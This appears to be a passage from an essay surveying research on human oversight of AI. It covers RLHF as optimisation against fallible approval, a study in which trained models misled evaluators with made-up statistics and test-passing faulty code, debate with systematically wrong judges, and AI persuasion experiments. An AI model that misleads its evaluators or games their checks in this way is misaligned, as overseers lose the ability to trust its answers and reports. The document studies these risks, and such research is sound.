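A failed attack in any of these experiments might only mean that the model was poor. Researchers could reduce this doubt by first checking that larger, visible changes designed with the model can control the target's neurons or answers. If they could but small perturbations still had no effect after many rounds of refitting the model, the absence hypothesis would become much more plausible.

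## From 2024: human evaluators and the inputs an AI could find

AI developers already build models of human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they ask people to rate a language model's answers, train a second network (the reward model) to predict the ratings, and adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers more highly. RLHF has the structure of a black-box attack through a substitute model, although the developers want good answers.

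### Approval training as a search

Training a model on human approval reinforces whatever answers people approve, including some wrong ones. Suppose that evaluators approve 90% of a model's correct answers, 20% of its plainly wrong answers and 99% of its few wrong but very convincing answers. After each round, the developers discard the rejected answers and retrain the model to produce the three kinds in the same proportions as in the approved set.

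| Rounds | Correct | Plainly wrong | Wrong but convincing | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 63% |
| 4 | 97% | under 1% | 2% | 90% |
| 30 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 92% |
| 50 | 34% | 0% | 66% | 96% |

Training helps at first because it removes the obvious mistakes. After that, approval can rise further only if convincing errors replace correct answers. Nobody in the example intends to deceive anyone, and the approval rate doesn't reveal the problem because it never falls.

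Real training shows a similar curve. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes an experiment in which a large reward model stood in for human preferences and labelled the data used to train smaller ones. As the researchers optimised a language model against a smaller reward model, the score from that reward model kept rising, while the score from the large one peaked and then fell. The fall came later and was more gradual as the size of the smaller reward model increased.

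That experiment exposed errors in the reward model that people could still catch by reading the answers. Errors that the reward model has learned from people are harder to catch. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* warns that a judge who is right about nearly all natural inputs may still be unsafe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones.

### An earlier worry about human values

Contributors to online AI alignment forums had raised this problem years earlier. They suspected that people's values make sense in familiar situations but are almost arbitrary elsewhere. An AI sincerely trying to find what people like best might then end up searching for adversarial examples, such as an irresistible game or an extremely persuasive but mistaken moral argument. Manipulation also seemed easier than defence, because a manipulator only has to check whether the target has accepted an idea, while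 a defender has to tell manipulation from useful discussion.

One answer was that people can reason explicitly and feel confused when their reasoning and intuition disagree. This gives some protection, but wishful thinking can push both in the same direction. Another reader asked how values could be wrong if they are the standard. The reply was that people regard some values as more arbitrary than others, and would not want to keep one that came from a cosmic ray hitting their brain.

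A different objection came from a thought experiment in which copies of one person pass questions and answers to one another. A pattern of flashing lights that made each viewer copy it would soon die out, because a small copying error would break it. A lasting message has to survive such errors, as a very sad text might if it reliably made readers write more sad text. On this view, the strongest influences on people look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature and can arise without an attacker.

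This is a good argument about what spreads when people pass messages on, but it applies less to approval training, where an answer only has to mislead one evaluator once.

### More convincing, but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how approval training affects real evaluators, using two models with about 7 billion parameters each, which was small for the time. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Each task had 250 questions.

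The reading task used two reward models, one trained on ratings of arguments about this kind of question and the other on general preferences from ChatbotArena, a website where people compare chatbots. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually wrote two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they approved |
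|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers barely became more correct. With the specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for reading and spent slightly longer on the programs, so they had not become careless. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

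The trained models misled people in familiar ways, by making up statistics, quoting the passage selectively and no longer contradicting themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied on tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

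*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for this experiment. During training, the software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could score an argument only on how good it sounded. In a rerun, the trained model answered with the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

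Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training with the general reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the training with the specific reward or the programming experiment. About a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They nevertheless say in their forum post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

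In a reply included in the post, Wen's team argue that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that withholding the passage imitated evaluators who have no time to check it. But in their paper they had mentioned neither condition and had presented the training as standard practice.

The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training made the models misleading, but the finding that people approved more of the wrong answers still stands. If a model cannot know the answer and the judge used to train it cannot check the answer, the model can improve its score only by sounding better. Developers can avoid this on reading questions by supplying the passage, but they have no similar fix for questions that neither the model nor the evaluators can answer.

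### Checking an answer after seeing it

Scalable oversight is the attempt to let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested two simple ways to help people do this in *Confirmation Bias*. In their main experiment, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first said how likely each answer was to be right, then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

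Participants were right 74% of the time without the research questions and 73% with them. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all its answers would have done about as well with no research. The research questions were probably too weak to help. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions would lead a non-expert toward the truth.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. One person explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs.

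However, rising confidence in wrong answers does not by itself show bias. If 75% of answers start out right, and research exposes 40% of the wrong ones without casting doubt on any right one, a surviving answer is right with probability 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6), or 83%. A rational checker would therefore become more confident in every surviving answer, including the wrong ones. If the participants made a mistake, it was to assume that a short search in an unfamiliar field would have exposed an error. Measuring that mistake would require knowing how often their searches could have exposed one.

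Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model beat both the model and people working alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and those who had exchanged none did best. Participants may simply have relied on their own knowledge when they had it and trusted the model when they didn't.

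This strategy can work well without anyone detecting a mistake. If a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 60% of the rest, the pair scores 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%. But on questions the person can't answer, the pair is only as reliable as the model. In a preliminary experiment on hard questions with 192 people, the model alone scored 75% and people who could talk to it scored 69%.

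### Debate with a judge who is systematically wrong

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judge decides, so each side has a reason to expose the other's errors. This works only if the judge recognises an error when the other side points it out. In 2025 Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposed a way to allow for judges who are reliably wrong in some cases.

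He models the human as a function

*H*: *X* → Δ*Y*,

where *X* is the set of questions, *Y* the set of answers and Δ*Y* the set of probability distributions over answers. The output is a distribution because people vary. Asked whether a bridge's cables are thick enough, for example, people might say "yes" 70% of the time. If "yes" is correct, a majority vote of 101 people will be right more than 99.9% of the time. If "no" is correct, the vote will be wrong just as reliably. Asking more people removes random errors, but it makes this kind of systematic error more certain.

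Irving assumes that *H* is wrong on at most a share *ε* of questions drawn from some distribution *μ*, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice, one of the two systems, argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose a rule *R* that marks certain questions, and he may rewrite the judge's answer to any marked question. The limit is that

Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ *ε*

for a question *x* drawn from *μ*.

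Suppose *ε* is 1% and Alice claims that the bridge is safe for lorries. Her argument depends on the judge's answers about cable strength, a subject that makes up 0.6% of the questions in *μ*. Bob marks that subject, rewrites the answers and wins. If Alice has a second sufficient argument, based on load tests that make up another 0.7%, Bob would have to mark 1.3% of the questions to defeat both. That exceeds the limit, so Alice wins. If the judge's real errors are also within the limit, they cannot have spoiled both arguments. However, Alice loses when a true claim has only one good argument behind it.

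The assumption depends heavily on *μ*. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but skilled debaters could ask mostly about that 1%. Researchers can record the questions that trained debaters ask and measure people's errors on those. But they would then have to assume that people are reliable on a strange set of questions, which is harder to believe.

Bob's rule would also be far too large to write down, because it covers every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it whether to mark each question, resetting its memory every time. The organisers could check that the copy stays within the limit by testing it on questions drawn from *μ*. The copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving does not yet know how to avoid this.

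The computer scientist Wei Dai objected with an analogy in which the judge is an oracle that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Bob can mark every question relevant to that program, because these are a tiny fraction of questions about all programs. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. The objection assumes that Bob chooses his rule after hearing the topic. Measuring *ε* only on questions relevant to the topic would stop Bob from marking them all, but would again require trusting people on a narrow and possibly difficult set of questions.

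Another difficulty is choosing *ε* when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion in reply was to have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of questions. The other was to raise *ε* until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it a little. The second method would measure how much error the procedure can tolerate, but not how much error people make.

Two later papers from the institute develop the concern about human judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, considers AI agents that do safety research without trying to sabotage it. It argues that optimisation concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. For instance, suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and reviewers catch 80. If training removes those kinds of mistake, 20 remain and the reviewers catch none. The work is better,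 but the reviewers can't infer from finding no mistakes that none are left.

Bowkis and colleagues add that agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes. That would also weaken Alice's defence, which relies on one argument surviving when the other fails. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues propose studying the evaluators. The problems they list include biased judgement, conflicting values, limited attention, lack of expertise and difficulty imagining what would have happened otherwise. Both papers give arguments and research plans, so they do not establish how common such errors are.

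### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Persuasion experiments measure how far an AI can move people's opinions when someone instructs it to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The study covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

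Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, such as reframing an issue in moral terms, did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the person added only 0.4 points, and using ten times as much compute in training added about 1.6.

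The researchers also searched directly for persuasive replies. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in opinion, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for open models and about 0.6 for commercial ones, but made the open models slightly less accurate.

The most persuasive methods usually produced more factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. These methods also tended to produce more false claims. Of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was told to use information and 78% were accurate otherwise. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

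The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it did not become more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, false claims did not seem to increase persuasion beyond what the total number of claims would predict.

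*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, the best of whom could win £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
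| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their own earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterward, but their improvement could be due to chance. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

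In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children, so the effect extends beyond questionnaire answers. It is less clear how many people outside a paid study would read 300-word replies about politics. Developers' safeguards may not prevent the use of AI for political persuasion, since in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) four leading models of 2025 agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation.

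### Information or an exploit

An exploit would change a person's belief through some feature of the message that the person would not accept as a reason, such as a particular rhythm or sequence of words, much as a faint perturbation changes the label a network assigns. A person who changes their mind after hearing relevant facts has not necessarily been misled. If some of those facts are false, the person has been deceived, but through ordinary lying or careless talk.

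None of these experiments has shown an exploit of that kind. The instruction that worked was to use evidence, and the AI's advantage disappeared when it could not write more than its opponents. Even the misleading answers in Wen's experiment were recognisable as bad arguments and badly tested programs, which supports the forum writer's expectation that strong pulls would look like ordinary human nature. The closest result still comes from Dezfouli and colleagues, whose trained adversary steered people's choices in simple games through the timing of rewards.

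The trials could easily have missed subtler effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that earlier trials did not record how often models used manipulative cues or whether those cues were associated with changes in belief. People may also be swayed by the sheer number of claims, treating a long list as strong evidence without checking any of it. A limit on length reduces both the information they receive and the impression that the evidence is strong.

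Some of the effect may depend on trust that people would withdraw if they knew more. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an AI was less able to persuade people who had first played the part of a language model in training. The lesson cut the odds of persuasion by 42%, which would lower a success rate of 50% to about 37%. The result was only just statistically significant, and the lesson may have made people resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

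A better test would fix the claims in a message and let a program search only for the wording and order that change opinions most. Researchers would then show new people the optimised message and a plain version with the same claims. If the optimised version changed opinions much more, and readers could give no reason for preferring it, the information in the message could not explain the difference.
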